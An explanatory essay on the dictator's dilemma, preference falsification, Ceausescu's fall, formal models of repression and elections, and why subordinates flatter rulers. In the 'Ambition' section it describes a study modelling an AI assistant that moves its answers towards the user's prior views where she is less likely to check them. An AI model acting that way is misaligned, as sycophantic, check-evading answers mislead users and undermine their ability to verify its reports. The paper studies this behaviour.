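# Information distortion under autocracy and the dictator's dilemma

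## What is the dictator's dilemma?

The dictator's dilemma is that a ruler who frightens people gives them a reason to hide what they think of him. The more they fear him, the less he knows about his own support, and the less secure he is. The economist Ronald Wintrobe named the problem in the 1990s. Other writers have since used the name for a second problem as well, in which a ruler's own officials send him false reports about harvests, armies and much else. The fall of Nicolae Ceausescu, the communist ruler of Romania, shows some signs of both problems.

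### The speech in Palace Square

By the morning of 21 December 1989 the Romanian government had lost control of the city of Timisoara and was losing it in nearby towns. Ceausescu responded by holding a mass rally in Bucharest, broadcast live on radio and television. Hall (2009) reconstructs the day in *21 decembrie 1989*. Almost 100,000 workers, hand-picked from the capital's major factories, stood in the square below the Central Committee building. Organisers had told them where to stand, when to applaud and what to sing, according to the notes on *Video of Ceausescu's Last Speech, December 1989* in the online archive Making the History of 1989. A few minutes into the speech, a commotion in the crowd stopped Ceausescu in mid-sentence. The country heard screams and shouts of "Murderer!" and "Timisoara", and saw his stunned face, before the broadcast was cut. When it resumed about three minutes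 later, he announced a rise in the minimum salary and in pensions. He finished his speech, but within four days he and his wife were dead.

Nicolae Ceaușescu had some reason to expect applause at his 1989 rally. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes his speech in the same square in August 1968, when tens of thousands of Romanians cheered him for denouncing the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia. The paper concludes that by 1989 he was "apparently oblivious of his unpopularity", an inference from his expression on film and his decision to call the rally.

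Nobody has settled what set off the commotion. In early accounts it was a few hecklers, and in later ones a firecracker, which some Romanians blamed on a plot inside the Securitate, the secret police. Hall prefers the simpler explanation, given by foreign correspondents who were in Bucharest that day, that security forces used tear gas on demonstrators trying to get into the square. Transcripts of the security units' communications suggest that large groups were already shouting anti-government slogans at the surrounding intersections before the rally began. So men under Ceausescu's command knew that part of the city had turned against him, and the rally went ahead anyway. The crowd had hidden its opinion of Ceausescu, and Hall thinks the docile members of the party's top committee also kept quiet, not daring to contradict him about a rally that was probably his own idea.

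### Wintrobe's claim

*The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of Wintrobe's *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), starts from the idea that power over people cannot give a ruler access to their minds. He cannot use threats or money to find out whether his subjects worship him sincerely or because he commands it. Wintrobe's example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities began sending him every prize they had for the lyre. He saw their delegates before anyone else and invited them to dinner, where some begged him to sing, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

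Threats make subjects afraid to say or do anything that might displease the ruler. He therefore knows less about what they really think, which gives him more reason to feel insecure. Gehlbach and colleagues quote the claim in Wintrobe's book that the greater the ruler's power, "the more reason he or she has to be afraid". Wintrobe rightly qualified this argument with "it would seem", because the police who frighten people into silence can also put down a revolt.

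This account concerns what the ruler knows about his own support, not other information such as harvests or tank numbers. Wintrobe (2001), in *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*, restates the dilemma more plainly as the insecurity every dictator feels about how much support he really has. He concludes that repression alone will not keep a dictator in power, so successful dictators win the loyalty of some groups while repressing others.

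Caplan (1999), reviewing the book, explains that a ruler buys loyalty by paying supporters more than they could earn elsewhere, as some firms do. Supporters lose this premium if the ruler finds them disloyal. Caplan objects, however, that Wintrobe writes as if citizens support a politician in exchange for a dam or a bridge. Supporters and opponents can both use a bridge, so nobody has a selfish reason to give support in return. This objection applies less to salaries and posts, which a ruler can take away from individuals. But salaries and posts still don't solve the ruler's original problem, because well-paid people have good reason to look loyal whether or not they are.

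### The tyrant who could not enjoy praise

The idea dates back at least to the fourth century BC, when Xenophon wrote *Hiero*, an imagined conversation between the poet Simonides and Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse, about whether tyrants have pleasanter lives than ordinary people. Simonides supposes that tyrants at least hear pleasanter things, because courtiers praise everything they do and nobody abuses them to their faces. Hiero replies that he gets no pleasure from silence when he knows that everyone harbours evil thoughts against him, or from praises that "sound suspiciously like flattery", in the translation printed in Xenophon's *Scripta minora*. Simonides concedes that praise is sweet only from free men. Elsewhere in the dialogue, Hiero adds that people who serve out of fear imitate those who serve out of affection as closely as they can, and that plots against tyrants come most often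 from those who make the greatest show of loving them.

This is fiction, so it is evidence of what a Greek author found plausible, not of what the real Hiero knew. It may not be mainly about politics. Takakjy (2017), in *Xenophon the Literary Critic*, reads it partly as an attack on the previous century's victory odes, which in Xenophon's view harmed the reputations of the men they praised by focusing on wealth and status.

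Still, Hiero differs from Nero, who believed what he heard. Hiero practises discounting, which means correcting a report for the bias one expects in it, and he gives praise no weight at all. This protects him from flatterers but leaves him no better informed, because he cannot pick out the courtier who means it. Wintrobe's dilemma describes a ruler like Hiero, who is insecure because he knows how little he knows. A ruler in Nero's position, which seems closer to Ceausescu's on the balcony, feels perfectly secure and may be in greater danger as a result.

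### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran studied the same silence from the subjects' point of view. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he uses the term "preference falsification" for what people do when they publicly express views they don't hold because they fear the consequences of expressing their real ones. He defines a person's private preference as the position they would take in a secret ballot.

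His model gives each person a private position *x* and lets him choose a public position *y*. He chooses the *y* that makes the following sum as large as possible:

*V* = *R*(*y*) + *N*(*y* | *x*)

*R* stands for the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public, and it rises with the share of people who already support that side. *N* stands for the satisfaction of being honest, and it shrinks as the gap between *x* and *y* widens. The sum does not include the person's hopes for the country, because one person's declaration has almost no effect on who governs.

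While the opposition looks small, *R* favours the government, and even people who detest the government cheer for it. Suppose some minor event makes the opposition look larger. The people with the strongest private dislike of the government now find it worthwhile to switch sides. This makes the opposition larger still, which draws in people whose dislike is milder. A government can therefore lose its public support very quickly even if nobody's private opinion of it has changed.

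The broadcast of 21 December fits this account rather well. Romanians across the country heard others shout what they had kept to themselves, and that afternoon demonstrations spread through the major cities of Transylvania. Hall warns, though, that it is impossible to know how much the pictures influenced viewers.

Kuran's own cases include rulers who badly misjudged their position. Louis XVI of France thought his strongest support came from the middle class, which would form the backbone of the revolution. In June 1978, seven months before he went into exile, the Shah of Iran still believed the demonstrators were a fanatical fringe. Others also overestimated the Shah's security. The CIA judged his position very secure in September 1977, and Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the movement against him, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive it. Kuran later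 applied the theory to the revolutions of 1989 in *Now out of Never* (1991), where he argues that East Europeans "misled everyone, including themselves" by suppressing their hostility to their governments.

Preference falsification is the broader idea, since it describes how a whole society, including its ruler, comes to misjudge itself. Wintrobe's dilemma adds the claim that this makes the ruler afraid. Most of Kuran's examples, however, are of rulers who were calm until nearly the end. These examples cannot show how common such calm is, because Kuran deliberately picked revolutions that took people by surprise, which excludes cases where a ruler sensed the danger and prevented a revolution.

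### Hidden discontent and false reports

A factory worker who cheers against his will misleads the ruler about what people think of him. A provincial secretary who invents a harvest misleads him about conditions in the country. The secretary's lie is an example of upward misreporting, in which subordinates send false or slanted reports to their superiors.

The worker hides an opinion, which no inspector can observe, while the secretary misstates a fact that the ruler could in principle send someone to check, such as the tonnes of grain in a store or the number of tanks that will start. Hidden discontent threatens the ruler himself, but false harvest figures may deprive other people of food, as they did in China's Great Leap Forward, and leave him safe in office. Either problem can occur without the other. A popular ruler may still receive invented statistics, and a hated one may have accurate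 figures on steel. Both problems arise when an official has to report on the public mood. A secret-police chief, for example, has to find out what citizens are afraid to say and then report it to a ruler he also fears.

In the strict sense, Wintrobe's dilemma concerns citizens' hidden discontent, but some later papers define it more broadly. Gehlbach and Luo's 2022 conference paper, *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, took Wintrobe to mean that fear deprives a dictator of the information he needs both to govern and to hold on to power. The journal version (2025) narrowed the definition to information about discontent. *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) uses a broader definition, crediting Wintrobe with the claim that a dictator will never know the true state of affairs, and attributes the problem to advisers who misreport.

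A dictator's lack of information extends beyond his own popularity. In *Authoritarian Institutions*, a survey of research, Egorov and Sonin (2024) write that dictators end up in an informational vacuum "almost as a rule", though this is the judgement of two specialists and not a count of cases. They find the pattern surprising because even the most despotic ruler needs to know what his subjects want if he is to stay in power. The ministries, advisory bodies, intelligence services and military units that inform a democratic government fail to inform a dictator, and their structure often hinders them.

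Propaganda is what the state tells the public, so it differs from misreporting, which passes up to the leadership. On the evening of 21 December, Romanian television showed Ceausescu's speech a second time, with cheering dubbed over the commotion. This deceived nobody at the top, because Ceausescu had heard the commotion himself and whoever dubbed the tape knew what the original sound had been. A government can lie to its public every day and still keep accurate files for its own use, but upward misreporting makes those files inaccurate.

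### Fear, hope and the missing checks

Subordinates have two motives for telling a ruler what he wants to hear. They fear punishment, since an official who reports a failed harvest may be blamed for it. They also hope for promotion or favour, as the Greek cities did when they sent their prizes to Nero. The two motives can produce different falsehoods, because an official who only wants to be safe can report that he has met his target, while one who wants promotion has to report more than his rivals do.

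Both motives exist in any organisation with a boss, and elected leaders hear plenty of flattery. Autocracy strengthens both motives, partly because so much depends on one superior. An employee who angers a manager can look for another job, but Wintrobe, quoted by Caplan, notes that a dictator's subjects have fewer opportunities outside the system the government controls. An official who brings bad news may therefore lose his whole career, and under harsher rulers his life.

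The other reason is that an autocrat has few ways of checking what his officials tell him. Where the press is free, a reporter can visit a district that claims a record harvest. A court can make a minister produce his evidence. In an open market, the price of grain rises when grain is scarce, whatever the ministry has announced, and voters can express discontent anonymously at an election. No ruler has absolute power, as Egorov and Sonin point out, but consolidated authoritarian regimes typically have fewer checks and balances than democracies. Often the ruler has removed these checks himself, because newspapers that can report a shortage can also report who caused it.

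A dictator's choice of staff can make matters worse. Xenophon's Hiero complains that tyrants recognise brave, wise and upright men as easily as anyone else, but fear them: the brave may strike for freedom, the wise may plot, and the people may want the upright as their leaders. Once the tyrant has got rid of them, he has only the unrighteous, the vicious and the servile left to employ. This is now called the loyalty-competence trade-off, a ruler's choice between able subordinates, who may be dangerous to him, and loyal ones, who may be less able. The trade-off affects the information he receives, because an able adviser is more likely to notice that the figures are wrong, but the ruler also has more reason to suspect that adviser's warnings.

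## Does repression leave a ruler less secure?

Repression can make a ruler less secure, but does not always. A ruler who expands his police loses information and gains force at the same time. For Wintrobe, the effect depends on how a ruler combines repression with the loyalty he buys. Gehlbach and colleagues later weighed the lost information against the added force in a mathematical model, in which repression puts a ruler at risk of losing power only when his regime is moderately repressive.

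### Tinpots and totalitarians

*The tinpot and the totalitarian* (Wintrobe, 1998) starts from a distinction Jeane Kirkpatrick drew in *Dictatorship and Double Standards* (1982). She called dictators totalitarian if they intervene massively in people's lives in pursuit of a utopian goal. Others leave most people alone, repress them only as much as they must to stay in office, and spend the proceeds on themselves. Wintrobe calls these rulers tinpots, and his examples include Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines and the Shah of Iran. As he reads Kirkpatrick, both kinds stay in power by repression and differ mainly in how much they use.

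Wintrobe added loyalty to this account in a 1990 article and then in his book. In his model, as summarized in *Tinpots, Totalitarians (and Democrats)* (Islam and Winer, 2001), a ruler produces power from repression and loyalty, meaning how much people trust him or his regime. Each input adds less power the more of it he already has, and adds more when he has plenty of the other. He can build up loyalty by handing out money and privileges, and can also use it up. The economic historian Peter Howlett, reviewing the book in *Purge to succeed* (1999) for Times Higher Education, adds that loyalty is fixed in the short run while repression is not. A ruler in a sudden crisis can therefore send out more police, but he cannot quickly make people trust him.

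In Wintrobe's model, repression also affects how much loyalty people offer. A modest amount increases loyalty to the regime because contact with the opposition becomes riskier, but a great deal makes people expect to lose so much to punishments that they invest less in political loyalty of any kind. A tinpot stops well before this point, since he wants only enough power to survive. A totalitarian wants as much power as he can get, so he adds repression for as long as it strengthens him, and stops when he would lose more power through reduced loyalty than he would gain.

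The scheme has two other types, tyrants and timocrats. Tyrants want power as much as totalitarians do but have no mass party or similar institution to build widespread loyalty. Wintrobe puts Saddam Hussein's Iraq in this group. Timocrats rule for the good of their people and spend little on keeping power, so harsher rivals can easily overthrow them. Wintrobe names no contemporary example of a timocrat.

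The model makes a testable prediction about how dictators respond to economic growth. In the model, growth makes people more loyal under any regime. A tinpot then has more power than he needs, so he cuts repression and keeps the savings. A totalitarian uses the extra loyalty to repress people harder. In a slump, each does the opposite. Wintrobe expects timocrats to respond to growth as tinpots do, and tyrants as totalitarians do.

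Islam and Winer tested this on 128 countries between 1967 and 1992, using the Gastil indexes, which rate countries' civil liberties and political rights from 1 to 7. As Wintrobe predicted, growth went with less freedom in the countries they classed as totalitarian, and shrinking economies generally went with less freedom in tinpot regimes. But in one of the two main equations, growth also went with less freedom in tinpot regimes, which he did not predict. The test is also rather indirect, because Islam and Winer had no measure of loyalty. They instead sorted countries into types by their freedom scores in 1988, and those scores were part of what they were trying to explain. Caplan also doubts some of Wintrobe's own evidence. Wintrobe cites the Soviet Union as a totalitarian regime that became less repressive when its economy worsened, but Caplan thinks this confuses how prosperous a country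 is with how fast it is growing.

Wintrobe also applies the model to the Shah. In Howlett's summary, the Shah made the classic mistake of a tinpot by relaxing repression as the economy got worse. Kuran had argued that the Shah's mistake was believing that the demonstrators were a fringe. The two explanations are compatible, because a ruler who thinks he has few opponents has little reason to crack down on them. A ruler's choice between loyalty and repression therefore depends on how popular he believes he is, and Gehlbach and colleagues built their model around that belief.

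### The decision to mobilise

The 2024 version of the model has two players, a ruler and an opposition. Holding power is worth 1 to either of them. The ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither player knows which, but both start with the same estimate, *p*, of the chance that he is popular. They then act in this order:

1. Both players see a public signal of the ruler's popularity, such as a cheering crowd or an opinion poll. A popular ruler always gets a good signal. An unpopular ruler gets one with probability *q*, because some people pretend to support him.
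2. The ruler decides whether to mobilise his security forces. Mobilising costs him 1 − *π* and guarantees that he survives, so it leaves him with *π*.
3. The opposition sees what he has done and decides whether to challenge him, at a cost of *k*. A challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilised.

The repressiveness of the regime, *ω*, raises both *π* and *q*. It raises *π* because a harsh regime already employs security forces and need not rely on conscripts of doubtful loyalty. It raises *q* because, as in Kuran's model, harsher punishments lead more people to feign support. Gehlbach and colleagues call this loss of information the Wintrobe effect.

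A bad signal leaves nothing to decide. Only an unpopular ruler can get one, so he knows that the opposition will challenge him, and he mobilises. After a good signal, both players use Bayes's rule to work out the chance that he really is popular:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

The top of the fraction is the chance that people cheer because they like him, and the bottom is the chance that they cheer for any reason, including fear. If nobody pretends, *q* is 0 and the formula gives 1, so the cheering proves he is popular. If everybody pretends, *q* is 1 and the formula gives *p*, so the players learn nothing from the cheering.

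The opposition challenges an unmobilised ruler if it thinks the chance that he is unpopular is greater than *k*. When the good signal is convincing enough to prevent this, the ruler can safely do nothing. Otherwise he faces the dilemma, because he must either mobilise, and perhaps spend resources on stopping a threat that does not exist, or face a challenge that he will survive only if he is popular. He therefore mobilises when *π* is greater than the probability the formula gives.

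### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose that *p* is 0.3 and *k* is 0.4, so the opposition stays at home only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the ruler is popular. Suppose also that *q* and *π* both equal *ω*/(1 + *ω*), which is 0 without repression and approaches 1 as repression grows. The table shows what happens after a good signal at three levels of repression.

| Repressiveness (*ω*) | *q* and *π* | Belief that the ruler is popular | What the players do | Ruler's chance of survival |
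|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 68% | He does not mobilise; the opposition stays at home | 100% |
| 0.67 | 0.40 | 52% | He does not mobilise; the opposition challenges | 52% |
| 1.50 | 0.60 | 42% | He mobilises; the opposition stays at home | 100% |

There is no dilemma while *ω* is below about 0.40. Between 0.40 and about 0.90 the ruler gambles that the cheering is real, and above 0.90 he always mobilises. In the middle row, *q* is 0.4, so the belief that he is popular is 0.3/0.58, or about 52%. This exceeds the 0.40 he would keep by mobilising, so he takes the risk. But it is below the 60% needed to keep the opposition at home, so he falls nearly half the time.

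Gehlbach and colleagues conclude that the dilemma depends substantially on the opposition's beliefs, not only the dictator's. In the top row, there is a 32% chance that the ruler is unpopular despite the cheering, and he cannot tell whether he is. He is safe anyway, because the opposition does not know either and thinks a challenge is not worthwhile. He is in trouble when the cheering persuades him not to mobilise but does not deter his opponents.

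More repression therefore does not always mean less security. Before anyone has seen the signal, the ruler's chance of surviving is 100% as long as *ω* is below 0.40. It drops to 80% just above that level, falls to about 67% as *ω* approaches 0.90, and then returns to 100%. The risky middle range exists only for rulers who were initially unlikely to be popular, and with the other numbers unchanged, it disappears once *p* is above about 0.47.

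The return to safety at high levels of repression, though, depends partly on the model's assumption that mobilised forces always win and never change sides. In a mild regime with an *ω* of 0.25, a ruler who gets a bad signal can keep his office, but only by spending 80% of what it is worth.

The model's ruler also discounts applause perfectly, as Xenophon's Hiero tried to do. Gehlbach and colleagues cite Ceausescu as a ruler who gambled and lost, but if he was as oblivious as they think, he did not know he was gambling. If the ruler instead believes every cheer, as Nero did, while his opponents do not, he never mobilises after a good signal. At an *ω* of 1.50, he then falls 58% of the time. Above an *ω* of 0.40, any increase in repression makes this ruler less secure. So the claim that a more feared ruler is in more danger fits a deceived ruler better than the suspicious one Wintrobe had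 in mind.

### What a managed election can do

A ruler in the dangerous middle range would like his opponents to believe he is popular when he is, but not always to find out when he is not. Gehlbach and colleagues show that he can achieve this with a semicompetitive election, in which some opposition candidates may run but the ruler tilts the contest in his favour. He has to decide before the vote how far to tilt it, for example by choosing which candidates may stand and which cities will have observers.

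In the best design for the ruler, he always wins if he is popular, and if he is unpopular he wins as often as he can while a victory remains believable. In the middle row of the table, an unpopular ruler wins 71% of the time. A victory then raises the opposition's belief that he is popular from 52% to exactly 60%, and it stays at home. The ruler's chance of surviving after a good signal rises from 52% to 86%, because he now also survives when he is unpopular but wins. If he loses, everyone knows that he is unpopular and he falls.

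Elections make the ruler better off, but they do not always make him safer. With the same numbers, he is now willing to go without mobilising until *ω* reaches about 1.92, compared with 0.90 without an election. At an *ω* of 1.50, he used to mobilise and survive for certain, keeping 0.60 of the value of office. With an election he avoids that loss by not mobilising, and he prefers this even though he now has a 31% chance of losing power. The election also has to be more honest in a harsher regime, because cheering is weaker evidence of support. At this level of repression, a victory is convincing only if an unpopular ruler would win no more than 48% of the time.

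Gehlbach and colleagues then let the ruler choose in advance how repressive to be, up to a maximum that depends on factors such as the strength of his state and pressure from abroad. Without elections, his expected payoff reaches 0.64 at an *ω* of 0.40, then drops to 0.44 because the opposition starts to challenge him. It returns to 0.64 only when *ω* reaches 1.8, so he stops at 0.40 if his maximum is between 0.40 and 1.8. With elections there is no sudden drop, and he prefers an *ω* of 1, or as close to it as he can get. Elections and repression are complements here, since elections make more repression worthwhile.

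Elections replace repression when the maximum is just above 1.8. A ruler without elections then represses as much as he can, while one with elections still stops at 1. Once the maximum passes about 2.08 in this example, he represses as much as possible whether or not he holds elections. The paper's emphasis shifted between versions. In the 2024 abstract, Gehlbach and colleagues wrote that rulers who manage information in this way may prefer "more or less repression" than the dilemma alone implies. The abstract they published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in February 2025 ends on the possibility of "more rather than less repression".

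Researchers disagree about whether managing information and repressing people replace or reinforce each other. Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman distinguish "spin dictatorships", which mainly manage information, from "fear dictatorships", which mainly repress, which suggests that one can replace the other. *Competitive authoritarianism, informational authoritarianism, and the development of dictatorship*, a case study of Belarus under Alexander Lukashenko, describes the regime's change from spin to fear in 2020. Gitmez and Sonin (2023), in a paper also called *The Dictator's Dilemma*, find that propaganda and repression reinforce each other. In their model, repression removes the most sceptical citizens, so the ruler can more heavily influence those who remain.

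Some evidence suggests that elections help rulers, but it is hard to interpret. Przeworski (2022) notes in *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes* that leaders who hold elections of any kind, even without an opposition, can expect to stay in office longer than leaders who hold none. But secure rulers may be more willing to hold elections, so this does not prove that elections protect them. Przeworski also points out that communist governments that produced 99% turnout with a single list of candidates were demonstrating their control, not their support. Ceausescu's Romania held elections of this sort, with candidates only from an official front, so neither he nor anyone else could have learned from them how popular he was.

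A ruler can also misjudge how much to cheat. In the middle row of the table, if the opposition believed that an unpopular ruler would win 80% of the time instead of 71%, a victory would raise its belief only to 57%, and it would challenge him anyway. Higashijima, in *The Dictator's Dilemma at the Ballot Box*, argues that a heavily manipulated election loses the benefits of holding one, while a very open election is hard to win by a large margin. He finds that rulers who get the balance wrong can face protests, coups and opposition victories. Augusto Pinochet in Chile and Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland both had to step down after losing votes they had allowed. Higashijima also argues that rulers who can win support by distributing economic benefits cheat less, which suggests that a ruler can buy loyalty, as Wintrobe describes, and still hold a fairly honest election.

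### Threats and lies from inside the regime

In the model, the ruler's popularity is fixed before the game begins, whereas Wintrobe's rulers can buy support. Przeworski complains that many models of autocracy ignore what governments do for people. Average incomes in China have risen sixfold since 1978, and he doubts that the Communist Party owes its support to its skill in managing information. He knows of no evidence that manipulating information has ever saved an autocrat who would otherwise have fallen.

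The opposition in the model is also a single player that can act whenever it thinks its chances are good. Real opponents have to act together, and each would rather let others take the risk. *A more general model* (1998), another chapter of Wintrobe's book, describes this as an immense help to dictators. A ruler may therefore survive long after most people have turned against him, and the single-player model probably overstates how readily a doubtful public will test him.

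A larger gap is that the model is mainly about popular revolt, while the same chapter lists three other ways dictators fall: a plot by associates, the loss of powerful bureaucracies such as the army, and foreign intervention. Drawing on counts by the political scientist Milan Svolik, Przeworski says that only about one in eight authoritarian breakdowns follows from mass protest. He adds that revolts and plots are often hard to tell apart, because protests divide the ruling group and news of those divisions brings more people onto the streets. Still, a ruler who knew exactly what the public thought of him could be overthrown by a general whose opinion of him he didn't know.

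Repression may even increase this danger, because the ruler needs other people to carry it out. Gehlbach and colleagues cite research on a "punisher's dilemma", in which the agents of repression demand more pay as the threat to the regime grows, until the ruler may be unable to make his threats credible. Gehlbach has also worked on a separate model in which the ruler must decide whether to recruit an agent at all, knowing that the agent may later replace him.

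The model also has no officials who misreport. The ruler and the opposition see the same signal and share the same doubts, which is plausible when the signal is a crowd in a public square. But much of what a ruler knows comes from police chiefs and provincial secretaries, who have their own reasons to make the news sound better. His opponents do not depend on those reports and can talk to their neighbours. If officials report bad news as good, the ruler will be more confident than his opponents think he should be, and he will leave his forces in barracks when a challenge is most likely to succeed.

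## Why do subordinates tell rulers what they want to hear?

Subordinates tell a ruler what he wants to hear because he controls their careers and often can judge a report only by whether it sounds right to him. Some are afraid, some want promotion, and some are trying to keep up with rivals. These motives lead to different kinds of false report. The best-known theory of the problem is about ordinary firms, not dictatorships.

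### Prendergast's yes men

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) considers firms that evaluate workers by a supervisor's opinion instead of a measure of output. The economist Robin Hanson explains the basic model in *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. A boss needs to know some number *X*, such as the best setting for a machine. A worker can investigate and produce an estimate *S*, which is more accurate the harder he works. The boss also has a rougher estimate, *B*. Nobody will ever learn the true value of *X*, so the boss can only pay the worker for reporting a number close to *B*.

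This works well as long as the worker has no idea what the boss thinks. Both are estimating the same number, so the worker's best guess at *B* is his best guess at *X*, and he does best by working hard and reporting honestly. But if he picks up a hint of the boss's opinion, his best guess at *B* differs from his best guess at *X*, and he earns more by reporting what he thinks the boss believes.

As an illustration, suppose an official's own enquiries put a harvest at 100, but he believes the ruler expects 200. He gives a weight of 0.6 to pleasing the ruler and 0.4 to his own findings, so he reports:

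0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 200 = 160

The weight of 0.6 can result from how much each man knows, whatever the official's character. Suppose all errors follow a bell curve. The official's estimate has an error with a variance of 1, the ruler's has a variance of 2, and the rumour the official has heard about the ruler's estimate adds a further error with a variance of 2. If the official has no other information, his best guess at the ruler's estimate is 160. His best guess at the truth is 120, because the ruler's opinion contains some information that an honest official would take into account. So 20 of the 60 he adds to his own estimate is a reasonable adjustment, and the other 40 is flattery.

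The official also has a reason to study the ruler's opinion instead of the harvest. In this example, the expected squared gap between his report and the ruler's estimate is 1.2. Halving the variance of his own error by visiting more fields reduces the gap to 1.11, while halving the variance of the error in the rumour by cultivating a palace secretary reduces it to 0.75, an improvement about five times as large. The ruler gains nothing from the second effort because he already knows his own opinion.

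A superior faces a trade-off between effort and honesty. Paying a worker for agreeing with the superior's view gives him a reason to work, but also a reason to slant his report toward that view. A flat wage removes both incentives. Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. He also concludes that the desire to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralised.

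Prendergast and Topel (1993) argue in *Favoritism in Organizations* that because supervisors have favourites, firms make pay less sensitive to performance and allocate rewards by bureaucratic procedure. Firms do this partly because monitoring supervisors' decisions directly would create yes men. A ruler who instead promotes and dismisses officials as he likes may get them to work very hard, but some of their effort will go into agreeing with him.

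Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that the trade-off between effort and honesty is unavoidable. They show that under a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, the worker both makes the effort and tells the truth. Prendergast's result therefore depends on which contracts an employer can offer. An integrity contract is little help to an autocrat, though, because the worker has to trust his employer to honour it, and no court can force an autocrat to do so.

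Hanson has a different objection, that real bosses with yes men usually make their opinions clear. In the model, a boss should hide his opinion for as long as possible, because a worker who already knows *B* has no reason to investigate *X*. Hanson suggests in the Overcoming Bias post that these bosses may be showing dominance, or that they have bosses of their own, who will think less of a manager whose subordinates disagree with him. Similarly, a provincial secretary wants his counties to agree with him before he reports to the capital, so he has good reason to let them know what he thinks.

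In these models, fairly mild risks can be enough to make a subordinate tell a superior what he wants to hear. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025), which applies Prendergast's theory to organisations in general, describes two such risks. A superior who is contradicted may doubt the subordinate's competence, or may audit the subordinate's reasoning, which causes friction.

Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, replied that the real problem lies in government, since firms that rely on yes men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. This argument concerns how long such firms survive and doesn't show how common yes men are in firms. But bankruptcy is another check that an autocracy lacks, since a state can continue to operate with false harvest figures.

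### How small distortions add up

A ruler seldom gets harvest figures directly from the person who weighed the grain. The figures pass through a village, a county, a province and a ministry, and people at each level can adjust them. Suppose the real harvest is 100 and five levels of officials each add 15% to the figure they receive. The reported harvest rises to 115, 132, 152, 175 and finally 201. The ruler receives a figure twice the real one, although each official's exaggeration was small enough to pass for optimism.

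A ruler who knew this was happening could divide the figure by two, though he rarely knows the rate. Conformity does more damage. Suppose instead that each of the five levels moves the figure 60% of the way towards the 200 that everyone thinks the ruler expects. A harvest of 100 becomes 160 at the first level, 184 at the second and 199.0 at the fifth. A harvest of 50 becomes 198.5 at the fifth. The ruler hears almost the same number after a poor harvest as after a disastrous one, and he would need to know the officials' habits implausibly well to tell the two harvests apart.

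Both calculations assume that every level distorts in the same direction, which will not always be true. An official who has to deliver grain in proportion to the harvest he reports has a reason to underreport it, and this may offset some of the overstatement by officials above him.

### Ambition

An ambitious official wants the ruler to think well of him, but agreeing is not always the best way to impress him. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a source that wants to look better informed than it is. Their source is an AI assistant whose maker has overstated its reliability on the user's topic, but they build on earlier models of human experts. Well-informed experts trust their own evidence, so their answers often differ greatly from what people already believed, while poorly informed experts have less evidence and stay closer to existing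 beliefs. A source that wants to pass for well informed should therefore exaggerate by giving answers further from what the listener expects.

In the model, this is the best policy if the listener is equally likely to check every answer, even if she checks them all. But if she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the source moves some of its answers towards her existing opinion, where she is less likely to check them. If officials respond in the same way, a ruler who sends inspectors only to districts that contradict him gives his officials a reason to agree with him. The comparison is loose because the model's listener knows how the source adjusts its answers, while a ruler doesn't usually know this about his officials.

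Advisers may also distort their advice when they and the ruler want nearly the same thing. Economists call a claim cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies cheap talk by an adviser who agrees with the decision-maker about which project is best but always wants some project to go ahead, while the decision-maker might prefer to do nothing.

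In their example, project 1 is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and project 2 is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6. Only the adviser knows the actual values. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 5.25 to the decision-maker. If the adviser always recommended the better project, she would accept project 1, because it is better only when it is worth 7. She would reject project 2, because it would be worth 5 on average when he recommended it.

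The adviser therefore panders. When project 1 is worth 1 and project 2 is worth 4, he recommends project 1 anyway 40% of the time. Holding back some of the weaker cases for project 2 makes his remaining recommendations of it more believable, but the decision-maker still accepts only a quarter of them. Unlike Prendergast's worker, who guesses at someone else's private opinion, the adviser leans towards the project with the lower average value because it looks better once an adviser has recommended it. A minister determined to build something may likewise propose the scheme that is easiest to get approved, even if he knows of a better one.

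Ambition can also lead advisers to support risky plans. Axelrod and Page, in *Rational sycophants and catastrophic risks* (2026), define a "rational sycophant" as an adviser who supports an action he expects to be harmful because supporting it benefits him. Suppose a war has an 80% chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 20% chance of bringing a loss of 100. The average result is a loss of 12. An adviser who expects a promotion if the war goes well and an equally large demotion if it goes badly can still expect to gain by supporting it, because it will probably go well. Axelrod and Page find that this can happen whenever a plan usually succeeds but does harm on average.

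Their historical examples include the Vietnam War and the Challenger space shuttle disaster. In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'* (2026), Axelrod says that sycophancy probably also contributed to Russian leaders' unwarranted optimism about attacking Ukraine and American leaders' unwarranted optimism about attacking Iran. The model shows that advisers could rationally have supported such decisions, but it doesn't show that they reasoned this way. They may have shared their leaders' optimism.

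### Rivalry

Officials who want promotion usually compete for a limited number of posts. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins (2007) model employees who gather information, make investment decisions and compete for promotion. The employees become yes men when their supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives later. Both conditions seem likely under a dictator who has firm views and no free press.

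Nyman and Cummins suggest a bigger reward for winning as one remedy, whereas in Prendergast's model, weaker incentives can be better. So it is hard to say in general whether larger rewards make officials more or less honest. The effect depends partly on whether their superior ranks them against each other or compares each report with his own opinion.

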